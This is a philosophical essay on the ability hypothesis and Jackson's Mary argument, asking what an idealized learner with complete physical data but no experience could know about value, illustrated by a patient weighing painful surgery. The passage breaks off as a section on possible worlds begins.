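# The ability hypothesis and what a third-person value learner can know about value

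## The question and the learner it concerns

The ability hypothesis is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it means to know what an experience is like. Someone who has tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, knows what it is like to taste it, unlike someone who has only read about it. Laurence Nemirow argued in a 1979 dissertation that the difference lies in what the taster can do. David Lewis took up the idea and gave its best-known statement in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), which holds that knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognize it. On this view, the taster has gained these abilities rather than a fact about the taste that was missing from the books.

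Philosophers have argued over the hypothesis mostly because it bears on physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. It also matters for knowledge of value. People care about many things because of how those things feel. A learner that had every physical fact about human beings, but had never felt pain, relief or anything else they feel, would seem to be ignorant of something important about what matters to them. But if knowing what pain is like is an ability, the learner may not be ignorant of anything, only unable to do certain things.

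### Mary and the knowledge argument

Nemirow's and Lewis's view is best known as a reply to a thought experiment. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television monitor. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and finds out which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this leads, through the nervous system, to a person's saying that the sky is blue. Eventually she has all the physical information about what goes on when people see the sky or a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that when she was let out, she would learn something about the world and about other people's experience of it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there must be more information than that.

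Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, put this "knowledge argument" into numbered steps, which come to the following:

1. While she is in the room, Mary knows every physical truth about other people.
2. While she is in the room, Mary does not know every truth about other people, because she learns one when she leaves.
3. So some truths about other people are not physical truths, and physicalism is false.

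Jackson used "physical" very broadly, to cover completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology as well as functional roles, meaning the causal relations between a mental state and stimuli, behaviour and other states. Mary could not have inferred from all this knowledge what seeing the red tomato would be like, however hard she thought.

For questions of value, the most important detail is that Mary was ignorant of other people's experiences. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know, so a physicalist can agree that she learns something about herself. Jackson's objection was that other people's experiences had always had a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. Ignorance of this feature is fairly harmless in the case of colour, but Jackson's list of what physical information leaves out began with the hurtfulness of pains, and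 ignorance of that looks like ignorance of what makes pain matter.

Physicalists can respond to the argument in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes a weak conclusion, that Mary gains some knowledge that is not physical knowledge, from a strong one, that she learns of a fact that is not physical. A physicalist can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. Suppose John has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam without knowing that he himself is there. When he works it out, he comes to know a fact he already knew in a new way, and perhaps Mary does the same. Nemirow and Lewis concede less. They deny that Mary gains any propositional knowledge, meaning knowledge that something is the case.

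Jackson later gave up the knowledge argument. Byrne (2006), in *There's Something About Mary*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, reports that Jackson came to agree with Nemirow and Lewis about what happens to Mary on her release, though by a different route. Others still defend the argument, and it remains the clearest way of stating what a learner without experience might be missing.

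### A learner with all the data and none of the feelings

Suppose Ruth, who is sixty, has a badly damaged shoulder. Her surgeon offers an operation that will probably restore the use of her arm but will cause about three months of severe pain. She has to decide whether to go ahead.

The third-person value learner (from here on, the learner) is in Mary's predicament, but it is trying to find out about value. It has complete physical data about Ruth and everyone else. These data cover their behaviour, including what they would do in situations that will never arise; their reports, including everything that earlier patients said about the operation before, during and after it; their brain states, in whatever detail is useful; and the laws that link brain states, behaviour and reports. The learner can reason without limit and makes no mistakes. But it has had none of these people's experiences.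 It has never been in pain and cannot call pain to mind. It does not matter whether it has no experiences at all or has experiences of some other kind, so long as they give it no idea of what the human ones are like.

Philosophers have described similar learners before. In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who studies human beings but has no sentiments of compassion or piety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Martian can predict everything that people will do and say at a ceremony for the war dead, but lacks the imagery and empathy that come from familiarity with such feelings. A case in Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) is even closer to the learner's, though it isn't about feelings. Lewis supposed that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, down to the masses and charges of his particles, as well as his history and the causal dependences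 among these facts. The problem is to work out from this what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

Lewis thought that common sense supplies the constraints for solving the problem. For example, the desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and should be more or less the ones we would have had in his place. The second constraint is awkward for the learner, which has no human desires of its own to start from. It would have to treat the constraint as a rule about how people resemble each other, and interpret Ruth, Karl and the rest of us together.

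The learner's "complete" physical knowledge need not include every physical fact. Byrne points out that Mary cannot very well know all the actual physical facts, since these presumably include the fact that no scientist is physically omniscient. He instead gives her the much smaller set of physical facts on which the facts about colour experience depend. The learner likewise needs only the physical facts that bear on people and on what is good or bad for them.

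No real system comes close to this learner. Real systems that learn about people, including artificial ones, work from a patchy record of choices and words and, at best, coarse measurements of a few brains. The idealization is still useful because it rules out two uninteresting explanations for error. A real system that misjudges how bad Ruth's three months will be may have too little data or a poor model of patients like her. The idealized learner has neither problem, so if there is something about value that it still cannot know, either its lack of experience is to blame or the physical facts never settled the matter. Lewis used his own all-knowing interpreter, the "mighty knower", in a similar way. It dramatized the question of how the physical facts about Karl fix the other facts about him, not how anyone could discover those facts in practice.

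Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, uses a similar device in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this problem wide open, because people make mistakes and the table does not show which actions are mistakes. The learner is better off, since it has Ruth's brain as well as her behaviour, but it faces the same difficulty. Even if it is certain that Ruth will refuse the operation, it cannot tell from that alone whether refusing is a mistake.

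### What the learner might be asked to know

"Knowing about value" can mean at least three things, and Ruth's case shows how they come apart.

- What people value. Does Ruth want the operation? Would she want it if she were less frightened? How much pain do people like her accept for the use of an arm? These are valuing facts, facts about what some person or group values, wants or would want.
- What is good for a person. Ruth may want to refuse although accepting would be better for her. This is an evaluative fact, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to the valuing facts. On ideal advisor theories, for instance, what is good for Ruth is what a fully informed version of her would want for the actual Ruth.
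- What is good or bad as such. Is severe pain bad, whoever has it? Are the three months a bad thing in themselves, even if they are worth going through? The answers are evaluative facts too, but they do not seem to depend on what Ruth in particular wants.

A learner could do well on one of these and badly on another. A learner with complete physical data could plausibly work out what Ruth wants. It is harder to see how it could learn from the data that her pain is bad, and not just that she and nearly everybody else try to avoid it.

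### The master argument

The ability hypothesis can now be turned into an argument that the learner is missing nothing of the factual kind:

1. Knowing what an experience is like consists in abilities to imagine, remember and recognize it.
2. Gaining an ability rules out no possibility about how the world is.
3. The learner has every physical fact about people.
4. The physical facts settle the facts about value.
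5. So the learner lacks no fact about value.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Lewis. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that knowing what it's like is not a matter of eliminating possibilities that were open before. His test for gaining information is whether one rules out some way the world might, for all one knew, have been. This test is easy to overlook. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, complains that almost everyone who writes about the hypothesis takes it to exclude any kind of knowledge-that, and traces this reading to a passage whose meaning depends on what Lewis meant by "information". The master argument needs only the claim about possibilities. When the pain starts, Ruth may well exclaim "so this is what it's like", but if premises 1 and 2 are true, she has not learned that she lives in one kind of world rather than another.

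The next section covers the objections to both premises. The objections come up again, in a stronger form, in the section on whether feeling pain teaches that pain is bad, since someone could accept Lewis's account of the taste of Vegemite and still think that agony is different.

Premise 3 describes the learner and is true by stipulation. One can dispute it only by denying that such a learner is possible or that it could learn physical facts from data.

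The argument depends most on premise 4, that the physical facts settle the facts about value. In other words, value supervenes on the physical, so there can be no difference in value without some physical difference. If a second Ruth were physically identical to the first, in identical surroundings, she would want the same things, the same choice would be good for her, and her pain would be just as bad. Lewis presupposed this about wants, taking it that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they desired. For goodness and badness the premise needs a separate defence, and the section after next is about whether it has one.

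Supervenience is a weaker claim than reducibility. Jackson mentions a view of beauty on which two worlds that agree in all natural respects must agree in all aesthetic qualities, even though nobody can reduce the aesthetic qualities to natural ones. Value might be like that. But Jackson adds in a parenthesis that the natural respects include the experiences of sentient creatures. Almost everyone would agree that value supervenes on the physical facts and these experiences. Premise 4 leaves the experiences out, which is harmless only if the physical facts already determine them.

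On Lewis's understanding of information, the conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. If the learner's data rule out every world that differs physically from ours in the relevant respects, and value never differs without a physical difference, then the data settle every question about value. Premises 1 and 2, the claims about ability, are included to defend premise 4 against an objection based on Mary's case. If she had discovered a further, non-physical fact about how red looks, there would presumably be a further fact about how Ruth's pain hurts, and the badness of the pain might well depend on it.

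There is also a gap between 4 and 5. Byrne borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. The fact that a bottle contains CH3CH2OH determines that it contains alcohol, but no one could get from the formula to the word "alcohol" by reasoning alone. Perhaps the learner similarly has data that guarantee that Ruth's pain is bad, but no way of arriving at that thought. It would then lack no information in Lewis's sense, though in an ordinary sense there would be something it did not know. This gap belongs with premise 4, and much the same considerations bear on both.

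### What the abilities might still be for

If the argument succeeds, the learner has all the facts about value but may not be able to do as much with them as someone who has been in pain.

Lewis gives a reason to doubt it. He imagines a device that combines a data bank with a pattern recognizer. The data bank stores information and draws inferences from it. The recognizer makes a template of each pattern it is shown and applies the template to later ones. There is no reason to expect such a device to be able to make a template from a description alone. If it has a description of a pattern on file but has never been shown the pattern, it lacks an ability but no information. Lewis adds, however, that it does lack "information in usable form". This concession doesn't weaken his defence of physicalism, which is a doctrine about what facts there are. But usable form could be most of what matters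 to someone who has to advise Ruth.

He also counted prediction among the abilities. People who know what Vegemite tastes like can easily tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream by imagining it and seeing how they react. Ruth can do something similar if she once broke the same shoulder and remembers it. The learner would have to calculate her reaction from her nervous system, and by hypothesis it would get the answer right. So for prediction, the learner may lack only an easier method, at least when the data are complete.

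It is less clear that calculation can replace imagination when Ruth has to judge whether the pain is something to mind, or to weigh three months of it against ten years with a working arm. Jackson remarks that Mary had always been mystified by why her friends thought her so deprived, and that she would understand once she was released. Yet in the room she presumably already knew that they thought so, and could have predicted everything they said about it.

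## The ability hypothesis and the main objections to it

### Which abilities?

Nemirow and Lewis proposed different lists of abilities. Nemirow published a short version of his dissertation's argument in a 1980 review of Thomas Nagel's *Mortal Questions*, and a longer one in 1990. Nanay (2009), in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, quotes the longer version as saying that knowing what an experience is like is the same as knowing how to imagine having it. In the postscript published in his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis listed the abilities to recognize the experience, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by "imaginative experiments". By 1988 his list was remembering, imagining and recognizing. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, notes that in 1995 Lewis mentioned only recognizing and imagining. These differences matter because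 some objections defeat one list but not another.

Defenders of the ability hypothesis tried to make Mary's progress look ordinary by comparing it to learning a skill. Coleman recounts in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* that Nemirow compared it to learning to wiggle one's ears and Lewis to learning to use chopsticks. D. H. Mellor, a philosopher who defended a similar view in the 1990s, compared it to learning to ride a bicycle. People don't learn to ride from books, but nobody concludes from this that bicycles have non-physical properties. Lewis used the hypothesis to defend physicalism. Mellor rejected physicalism, so the hypothesis does not depend on it.

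### Information and possibilities

A person gains information, in Lewis's sense, when they rule out some way the world might have been. When a scan shows Ruth's surgeon that the tendon is torn, the surgeon rules out the possibility that it is whole. Someone who then learns the Russian for "the tendon is torn" can express the finding in a second way but rules out nothing new. A student who follows the proof of a theorem also rules out nothing, because the theorem is true in every possible world. So a person can have all the information, in this sense, and still have plenty to learn.

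In the postscript, Lewis first presented the case against his own view, using Vegemite as the example. You can't know what Vegemite tastes like until you taste it, or until someone artificially produces the same experience, or traces of it, in you. Nothing physicalists can tell you will help. The opponent concludes that tasting it gives you a kind of information that physicalists overlook entirely. Lewis called this supposed information "phenomenal information" and its special subject matter "qualia".

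Lewis accepted every step except the last, which would have committed him to saying that two possibilities could be physically identical and still differ in how Vegemite tastes. He also did not want to claim that lessons in physiology could teach someone the taste. He therefore denied that knowing what it is like is a matter of having information. He treated phenomenal information as unnecessary metaphysics that his opponents had added to Mary's story. Stoljar objects in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* that the story impresses even people who have no metaphysical theory to defend, so something in ordinary thinking must already make it look as if she learns a fact.

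In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis also argues that a science of the non-physical would not help Mary. If physicalism were false and there were a mature science of the non-physical side of the mind, she could study it in her room and still not know what red looks like. The original argument began with the observation that lessons don't help her, and this holds whatever the lessons are about. So if phenomenal information exists, a complete dualist science would leave it out just as physics does. A dualist can reply that some facts are open only to those who have had the experience. That may be so, but then adding non-physical things to the world does nothing to explain Mary's ignorance. Likewise, if people had souls and the learner had complete data about those too, it would still not know what Ruth's pain is like.

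Lewis used his device, a data bank joined to a pattern recognizer, to illustrate how someone could have full information and still lack an ability. He compared it to a clock radio, which is also two machines in one case. He concluded only that we "might be rather like that".

The philosopher David Papineau later described a mechanism that would make us like that. On his account, which Raymont reports, a person who imagines or recalls an experience from the inside re-creates a faint copy of it, and the brain needs an original to copy. If he is right, experience is the normal cause of the abilities for a fairly mundane reason, much as one needs a key to cut a duplicate.

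The idea of a mould also exposes a flaw in the second premise of the master argument, that gaining an ability rules out no possibility about how the world is. This is false as a general claim. Lewis conceded, in a passage that Coleman quotes, that if you want to know how to open the combination lock on a bank vault, information is all you need. Someone who gains that ability rules out every combination but one. So the premise has to be about the abilities to imagine, remember and recognize an experience, and it needs its own argument. There is a partial argument in the learner's case. The learner already has every physical fact, so any information it gained by acquiring these abilities would have to be a non-physical fact. But Mary's story was supposed to settle whether there are any such facts.

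### What Lewis was willing to grant

Lewis thought that Mary gains more than abilities, and Schwarz collects the passages that show it. She also gains indexical knowledge, the kind one expresses with words such as "I", "now" and "this". She comes to know that she is seeing colours now, which she could not have known earlier because it was not true then. She can also think of this kind of experience while having it, and wonder whether other people have the same kind when they look at ripe tomatoes. Lewis accepted all of this and denied only that such knowledge was strictly necessary for knowing what the experience is like.

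Lewis had little objection to the idea that Mary gains new concepts. If people think in an inner language, which he regarded as an open question, Mary may well acquire a new word in it, and with it a new way of thinking something she already knew. He doubted that this could account for her progress, since people who learn Russian also acquire new representations, and nobody supposes that there are facts only Russian speakers can know. *Reduction of Mind* (1994) lists acquaintance among the things that others say Mary gains, and adds that the various suggestions need not conflict. Lewis did not mind if people called some of these gains knowledge or even information, as long as none of them ruled out a possible world.

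In the second month after the operation, Ruth might think, "I can't take another month of this". The learner knows that she thinks this, which state of her nervous system "this" refers to, and whether she is right about how much she can take. But the learner cannot think the thought itself, because it has nothing in mind for "this" to refer to. By Lewis's standard, it is still no less informed than Ruth.

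Schwarz concludes that most objections do not address Lewis's actual claim. He argues that refuting Lewis requires showing either that the abilities are not necessary or not sufficient for knowing what an experience is like, or that gaining them always involves ruling out possible worlds. A reader commenting on his post suggested arguing directly that Mary rules out worlds, whether or not other people do so when they gain the abilities. Schwarz replied that this is hard to combine with accepting Lewis's account of the knowledge. If the abilities are enough for knowing what red is like, and someone could gain them without ruling out any worlds, it is unclear why Mary could not do the same.

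Lewis denied that a person who has an experience thereby knows exactly what it is, a claim Stoljar calls the identification thesis. If pain is a physical state, Ruth can be in agony without knowing which physical state it is, so she does not know its essence. Lewis thought the thesis was part of common sense, but false. Stoljar doubts that it is part of common sense. If physicalism is true, the learner, oddly, knows what pain is in this demanding sense, while Ruth does not.

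Some critics argue that Lewis was committed to the thesis anyway. On his later account of knowledge, we know whatever holds in every possibility that our evidence leaves open, and it leaves open only those in which our experience exactly matches our actual experience. If Ruth's pain is physical state P, and any matching pain must also be P, then she is in P in every possibility left open and so knows that she is in P. Stoljar replies on Lewis's behalf that two experiences can match by having the same causal role, even if different physical states play that role. This seems the right reply for someone who, like Lewis, defines experiences by their causal roles.

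### Know-how as knowledge of facts

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of propositional knowledge. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding one, that it is a way to do it, and thinks of that way in a practical manner. If they are right, Lewis cannot infer that Mary gains no propositional knowledge from the fact that she gains know-how.

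Stoljar sets out the difficulty as a dilemma. Let *p* be the proposition that someone knows when she knows how to imagine red. If Mary already knew *p* in her room, she gains no know-how when she leaves, and Lewis cannot use know-how to explain why she seems to learn something. If she did not know *p*, she gains propositional knowledge when she leaves. But if physicalism is true, *p* cannot be the sort of proposition that distinguishes between possible worlds, and Lewis was scathing about attempts to explain Mary's case with any other sort. He listed six ways of missing the point of the knowledge argument, and by Stoljar's count at least four of them involve this idea.

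Yuri Cath, in a 2009 paper that Stoljar discusses, took the second option. Mary may have known the proposition all along, but not under the right mode of presentation, meaning the right way of thinking of it. Stoljar takes the first. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play, though she no longer can. Similarly, Mary in her room may know how to imagine red but be unable to do it until she has seen something red. To explain why the ability she gains might be called knowledge, Stoljar distinguishes two readings of "Mary knows what it is like to see red". It can mean that she knows the answer to a question, as in "she wonders what it is like", or that she knows a certain kind of experience, as in "she loves what it is like". He thinks Lewis had the second reading in mind. Knowing a thing need not consist in knowing truths about it.

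This has trouble accounting for what Mary would probably say. Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, imagines her exclaiming that she always wondered what it would be like to see something red, and now she knows. She wondered about a question, so she is now claiming to know its answer. Cath suggests that she may know the answer in a distinctively phenomenal way, which would explain why she needed the experience, or at least the abilities that normally come from it. On his view, knowing an experience could consist of abilities or acquaintance, while knowing the answer could be propositional knowledge.

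One can also drop the term "know-how", as Nanay does, and speak only of abilities. This doesn't affect the master argument, which needs no particular theory of know-how. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their argument doesn't show that the proposition Mary comes to know is false in some world compatible with her physical knowledge. On Stoljar's version, the learner would know how to imagine Ruth's pain in the same sense that the armless pianist knows how to play. On Cath's version, the learner would know all the relevant propositions but lack a way of thinking of one of them.

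### Thoughts that contain "this"

Brian Loar argued that what Mary learns can be part of a longer thought. Someone who has just tasted Vegemite can think, "if it tastes like this, the children won't eat it". The first half of that thought can be true or false and helps support a conclusion. An ability cannot play that role, since there is no such thought as "if ear-wiggling, the children won't eat it". Similarly, Ruth seems able to reason with the thought "if the third month is like this, I should have refused", and only someone who has felt the pain can have it in that form.

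Loar, a physicalist, proposed that experience gives us phenomenal concepts, which pick out physical properties directly, without describing them. On this view, when Mary thinks "so red looks like this", she is using a new concept to think about a fact she already knew under a physical description.

Schwarz thinks Lewis granted enough to answer the objection. The sentence about Vegemite needs an indexical or a new concept, and Lewis allowed Mary both. Nemirow went further and tried to explain why such sentences only seem to report facts about the experience. Coleman finds Nemirow's answer unconvincing but thinks it forces a stalemate, in which each side repeats its intuition about whether the knowledge is factual.

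Lewis and Loar disagree about whether the new concept can be translated into the old ones. Lewis's comparison with Russian works only if it can, as Russian can be translated into English. He thought that if physicalism was true, a reasoner with all the physical facts could in principle work out the mental ones, so the learner could deduce everything about how Ruth feels. Loar thought that the physical facts determine how Ruth's pain feels, but that no amount of reasoning would take anyone from a physical description of the pain to a description of how it feels. On his view, the learner already has the fact about how she feels but cannot think of it in the way she does. On either view, the learner has no extra possibility to rule out.

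### Having the abilities without the knowledge

One can attack the hypothesis more directly by looking for someone who has the abilities without the knowledge, or the reverse. Earl Conee (1994) described Martha, who has never seen a certain shade of red but could easily visualize it as the midpoint between two shades she has seen. In a similar example from Raymont, Sally wants mauve wallpaper. The shop assistant shows her samples of two shades and says the shop also has one in between, but no sample of it. Sally could easily picture the missing shade but does not bother. She is able to imagine seeing it, but Raymont says she does not know what seeing it is like.

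This counts against Nemirow's version, and he can hardly call this way of picturing a shade cheating, since he had listed it among the normal ways of visualizing a colour. One might object that Sally's ability differs from that of people who have seen the shade, just as my ability to touch a basketball net by standing on a chair differs from that of a very tall player who needs no chair. Raymont answers that standing on the chair is a separate act that comes before touching the net, whereas Sally is already imagining the shade when she works it out from her two samples.

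Lewis's longer list of abilities lets him answer this objection, because Sally cannot remember seeing a shade she has never seen. Raymont objects that the list then requires too much. If Sally looks up and sees the shade for the first time, she knows at that moment what it is like, though she has no earlier experience of it to remember. Lewis could reply that the ability to remember comes with the experience itself, so she can already recall what she saw an instant ago. It is also far from obvious that Sally doesn't know what the shade is like before she sees it. Someone who can imagine a colour whenever she likes seems to be in much the same position as someone who has seen it and isn't thinking about it.

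Raymont's argument about recognition depends on evidence that people can recognize a kind of experience before having had it. In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know them apart by sight if he gained his vision. If he would, he could recognize the visual experience of a cube before ever having had one. Raymont cites an experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton (1979) gave twenty-nine-day-old infants either a smooth pacifier or one covered in small nubs to suck, without letting them see it. The infants later looked longer at the pacifier they had sucked. Raymont also describes a patient known as S.B., who gained his sight as an adult and could read capital letters at once because he had learned them by touch.

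This evidence does not seem enough to refute anyone. S.B. had been able to see until he was about ten months old. Another patient, Virgil, could read capitals as soon as his bandages came off but could not recognize a square or a circle. An infant that looks longer at a familiar shape may have recognized a pacifier rather than an experience. Raymont adds that his argument does not apply to colour, which we detect through only one sense. For the same reason, it is doubtful whether the argument applies to pain.

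All these people have had an experience close to the one in question. Martha has seen reds, and the infants had felt the nubs. The learner has never felt even a minor pain, so it has no basis for imagining Ruth's pain unless someone finds it another source. If the objection succeeds, knowing what Ruth's pain is like requires more than the ability to imagine it, perhaps actually imagining it at least once, and the learner lacks both the ability and this further requirement.

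### Having the knowledge without the abilities

Conee also described a Mary who cannot visualize anything. She knows what seeing red is like while she stares at a ripe tomato, but she cannot imagine it then or later. When Nanay discussed the case in 2009, he doubted whether there were any such people. Many people now report having no mental imagery, a condition that psychologists call aphantasia, though someone may have images and be unable to summon them at will. Conversely, some people who go blind late in life can still visualize red and surely know what it is like to see it, but they cannot recognize red because they cannot see it. Lewis could say that they would recognize the experience if they had it. Nanay thinks that this sets too low a standard for having an ability. By the same reasoning, we would all count as able to travel at the speed of light, because we could do it if we had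 the means.

In Michael Tye's example, Mary sees a specific shade of red, which he calls red17, and knows what it is like while she looks at it. Once she turns away, her memory is too coarse to distinguish it from similar shades, so she cannot remember, imagine or recognize that exact shade. Coleman, although a critic of the hypothesis, does not think that this refutes it. Perhaps Mary has the abilities only while she is looking, in which case she gains and loses the knowledge and the abilities together. That is possible, but it would mean that she has the ability to remember the shade only while she can see it and does not need to remember it.

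Kind, in *Mary's Powers of Imagination*, argues that Mary could imagine red before she left the room, though probably badly. A bad imagining is still an imagining, just as an expectant mother who pictures her baby as bald has imagined her own baby even if he is born with a full head of hair. So Mary can at most gain the ability to imagine red *correctly*, and Kind does not think this rescues the hypothesis. Mellor had proposed that one imagines an experience correctly if one would then recognize it on having it, but this again excludes people who have gone blind.

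Nanay proposes to repair the hypothesis by defining knowing what an experience is like as the ability to tell having or imagining that experience from having or imagining any other. The blind person can tell imagined red from imagined blue, and the person without imagery can tell the two colours apart when looking at them. One objection is that a taster with an exceptional palate can tell a particular Pinot Noir from every other wine at first sip, yet seems not to know what that wine tastes like. Nanay replies that his definition applies to kinds of experience, not single episodes.

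Nanay's version is probably the best defence against these cases, and it also suits the learner's situation. By looking at Ruth's nervous system, the learner can distinguish her pain from every other state she might be in, but it cannot distinguish these states by having or imagining them.

If the knowledge can exist without any of the abilities, the first premise of the master argument is false. But the example is compatible with several accounts of what that knowledge is. While she looks at the tomato, the Mary who cannot visualize may have a new concept, be acquainted with the tomato's colour, or know a new fact. In each case the learner would lack more than an ability, but we would need a further argument to show that it lacked a fact.

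### Do the abilities depend on the knowledge?

Coleman instead supposes, for the sake of argument, that Mary gains only abilities. Defenders of the hypothesis infer that she learns no fact, because learning to ride a bicycle, use chopsticks or wiggle one's ears involves learning no facts either. Coleman asks why books cannot teach these skills.

Coleman argues that learning a skill such as cycling requires first coming to know what certain sensations are like. A beginner on a bicycle has to find out how toppling and being balanced feel, and match those feelings to what the bicycle is doing, before he can ride without looking at the horizon. Someone who uses chopsticks well can tell by the feel of her fingers that they are slipping. An ear-wiggler practises in front of a mirror until he can feel when his ears are moving in a circle. These skills cannot be taught in a classroom because they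 depend on knowing what the sensations are like, which cannot be taught there either. Since the skills include this kind of knowledge, comparing it to them cannot show that it involves no facts. To find out whether it is factual, we have to return to the case of Mary and ask what she learns.

Coleman considers a robot that rides a bicycle without feeling anything, but sets it aside because the question is about the kind of ability that a conscious human being acquires. The robot's riding is no more relevant to that than an aeroplane's flight is to whether bats need to flap their wings. This reply may be fair when applied to Mary, but it is less convincing for abilities in general, because the robot example suggests that riding does not have to involve knowledge of sensations, and that people merely happen to do it that way.

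The argument also moves quickly from having a sensation to knowing what it is like. Lewis agreed that people normally need the experience before they can have the abilities, but he denied that the experience supplies some further knowledge on which the abilities rest. When the beginner notices the toppling feeling and leans the other way, he is recognizing a feeling he has had before, which is one of the abilities on Lewis's list. Coleman needs a reason to think that the beginner knows the feeling first and can recognize it as a result, because the examples are compatible with the knowledge and the ability being the same thing.

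Even so, Coleman is right that a missing ability does not exclude a missing fact. The bank vault example shows the same thing. We therefore cannot infer that the learner lacks no facts about value from the claim that it lacks only abilities. That inference also needs the fourth premise of the master argument, which the ability hypothesis can defend against Mary's case but cannot establish.

### Knowledge that ends with the experience

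Conee's own view was that Mary gains acquaintance with red. She comes to know the quality by encountering it, in something like the way one knows a person or a city. On this view she learns no new truth about red, because acquaintance is not knowledge of truths. Raymont is suspicious of Conee's requirement that Mary notice the colour, not just have it pass before her eyes, because it is hard to notice something without noticing that it is some way or other.

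Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, gives a new argument for the view. Suppose Mary looks at a red object and then returns to her black-and-white room. She still believes that she has just had an experience unlike any before. She keeps the disposition to recognize red, perhaps the ability to imagine it, and any name she gave the shade. Yet she seems to have lost some of what she knew while looking. Propositional knowledge and know-how do not usually vanish when an experience stops. Atiq concludes that Mary has lost acquaintance with the quality, and that being acquainted with a quality is itself a way of knowing it.

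Atiq supports this with two further cases. In the first, Mary keeps a perfect ability to visualize red, and knows from an oracle that she has kept it, but does not use it for many years. When she finally does, she would naturally feel that she had forgotten the colour. Atiq argues that since her ability never weakened, the loss must have come from not being acquainted with red, and must have been there seconds after she last saw it as well as years after. In the second, a procedure splits Mary's mind in two just after she forms the belief that this is what red is like. The left half keeps the belief, which is still justified by the experience in the right half, but no longer sees any red. It seems to have lost something, and Atiq argues that what it lost can't be a justified belief.

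A defender of the ability hypothesis can reverse the argument from the first case. Three seconds after Mary closes her eyes, nobody would normally say that she had forgotten what red looks like. If the passage of time makes no difference, then she hadn't forgotten it after ten years either, and her feeling of rediscovery was only the pleasure of seeing something vivid again. The second case is stronger, since the left half does seem worse off. But the defender can reply that it has lost the experience, and that it is disputable whether losing an experience is losing knowledge. Atiq doesn't much mind whether acquaintance is called "knowledge". He claims that it is worth having for its own sake to anyone who wants to understand the world.

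Cath shows that one can accept part of each view. Conee had allowed that knowledge of an experience might consist in acquaintance with it while one is having it, and that Lewis's abilities might preserve that knowledge afterwards. On this view, each ability is a way of becoming acquainted with the experience again. Pain may be an exception. Cath quotes the philosopher Barbara Montero, who says she can remember that labour pains hurt but not what they felt like.

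Montero's remark matters for Ruth. If knowing what severe pain is like requires being acquainted with it, and the acquaintance ends with the pain, then the learner lacks something that Ruth has during her three bad months. But Ruth also lacks it when she decides about the operation, and she may still lack it a year later when she says whether the operation was worth it. Her surgeon lacks it too, unless he is in severe pain himself during the consultation. On Atiq's view, almost everyone who makes decisions about pain shares the learner's ignorance when making them.

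### What the learner would lack

Even if these objections succeeded, none of them would show by itself that the learner still had some possible world to rule out. Showing that requires the original knowledge argument, or something else that establishes a non-physical fact.

| Objection | What the learner would lack if it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Know-how is knowledge-that (Stanley and Williamson) | An ability, or an old fact under a new mode of presentation |
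| What Mary learns can occur inside conditionals (Loar) | An old fact under a new concept |
| People can have the abilities without the knowledge (Conee, Raymont) | The abilities and something more, perhaps an actual imagining |
| People can have the knowledge without the abilities (Conee, Tye) | Something other than an ability; the cases do not settle what |
| The abilities presuppose phenomenal knowledge (Coleman) | Phenomenal knowledge, which may or may not be of a fact |
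| Some of the knowledge ends with the experience (Atiq) | Acquaintance |
| Mary learns a non-physical truth (Jackson in 1982) | A fact |

Stoljar's own objection does not fit into the table because it is not about what Mary gains. He thinks that the novelty of her experience is incidental, and that one can construct equally persuasive examples in which nobody has a new experience. The ability hypothesis does not address those examples. In his view, we are ignorant of some of the physical or other non-experiential facts, so our sense that experience is independent of "all the physical facts" shows only that it is independent of the ones we know. If he is right, philosophers have a poor idea of what the learner's complete data would contain, and should be wary of any intuition about what the learner could not work out from them.

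### Jackson's change of mind

By 2003 Jackson had become a physicalist and adopted the ability hypothesis as part of his reply to his own argument. His reversal is only a limited endorsement of the hypothesis. Kind notes that his main reasons for giving up the knowledge argument came from representationalism, the view that what an experience is like is a matter of how it represents things as being. On this view, when Mary sees the tomato she is in a new state that represents it as being a certain way. The redness that strikes her is a property that her experience attributes to the tomato, not an extra property of the experience that physics left out. Jackson used Lewis's abilities to explain why she seems to learn something, but Coleman points out that he gave no new defence of that explanation.

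Nemirow did defend them again in 2006. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Laurence Nemirow* page, he argued that the hypothesis explains both what knowing what it is like does for us and why it is tied to first-hand experience, without appealing to knowledge that no one can put into words. He had few allies by then, and Cath wrote in 2024 that the view has few proponents today. Most physicalists now explain Mary's new knowledge in terms of new concepts or acquaintance. This shift changes little for the learner, because all these physicalists agree that Mary's new knowledge, whatever it is, does not add to the facts. Jackson's route would change more. If what Ruth's pain is like consists in what it represents, for instance damage of a certain kind and severity in her shoulder, then the learner already has that information.

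## Whether every physical fact brings every fact about value with it

If the ability hypothesis is true and Mary learns no fact when she leaves her room, the master argument rests mainly on its fourth premise, that the physical facts determine the facts about value. An example with only four possible worlds shows how much this premise helps the learner know about value.

### Four possible worlds

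Let B be the state Ruth's brain is in when her shoulder hurts badly. Suppose that the world can vary only in whether Ruth's brain is in state B and whether it would be good for her if her present state ended.

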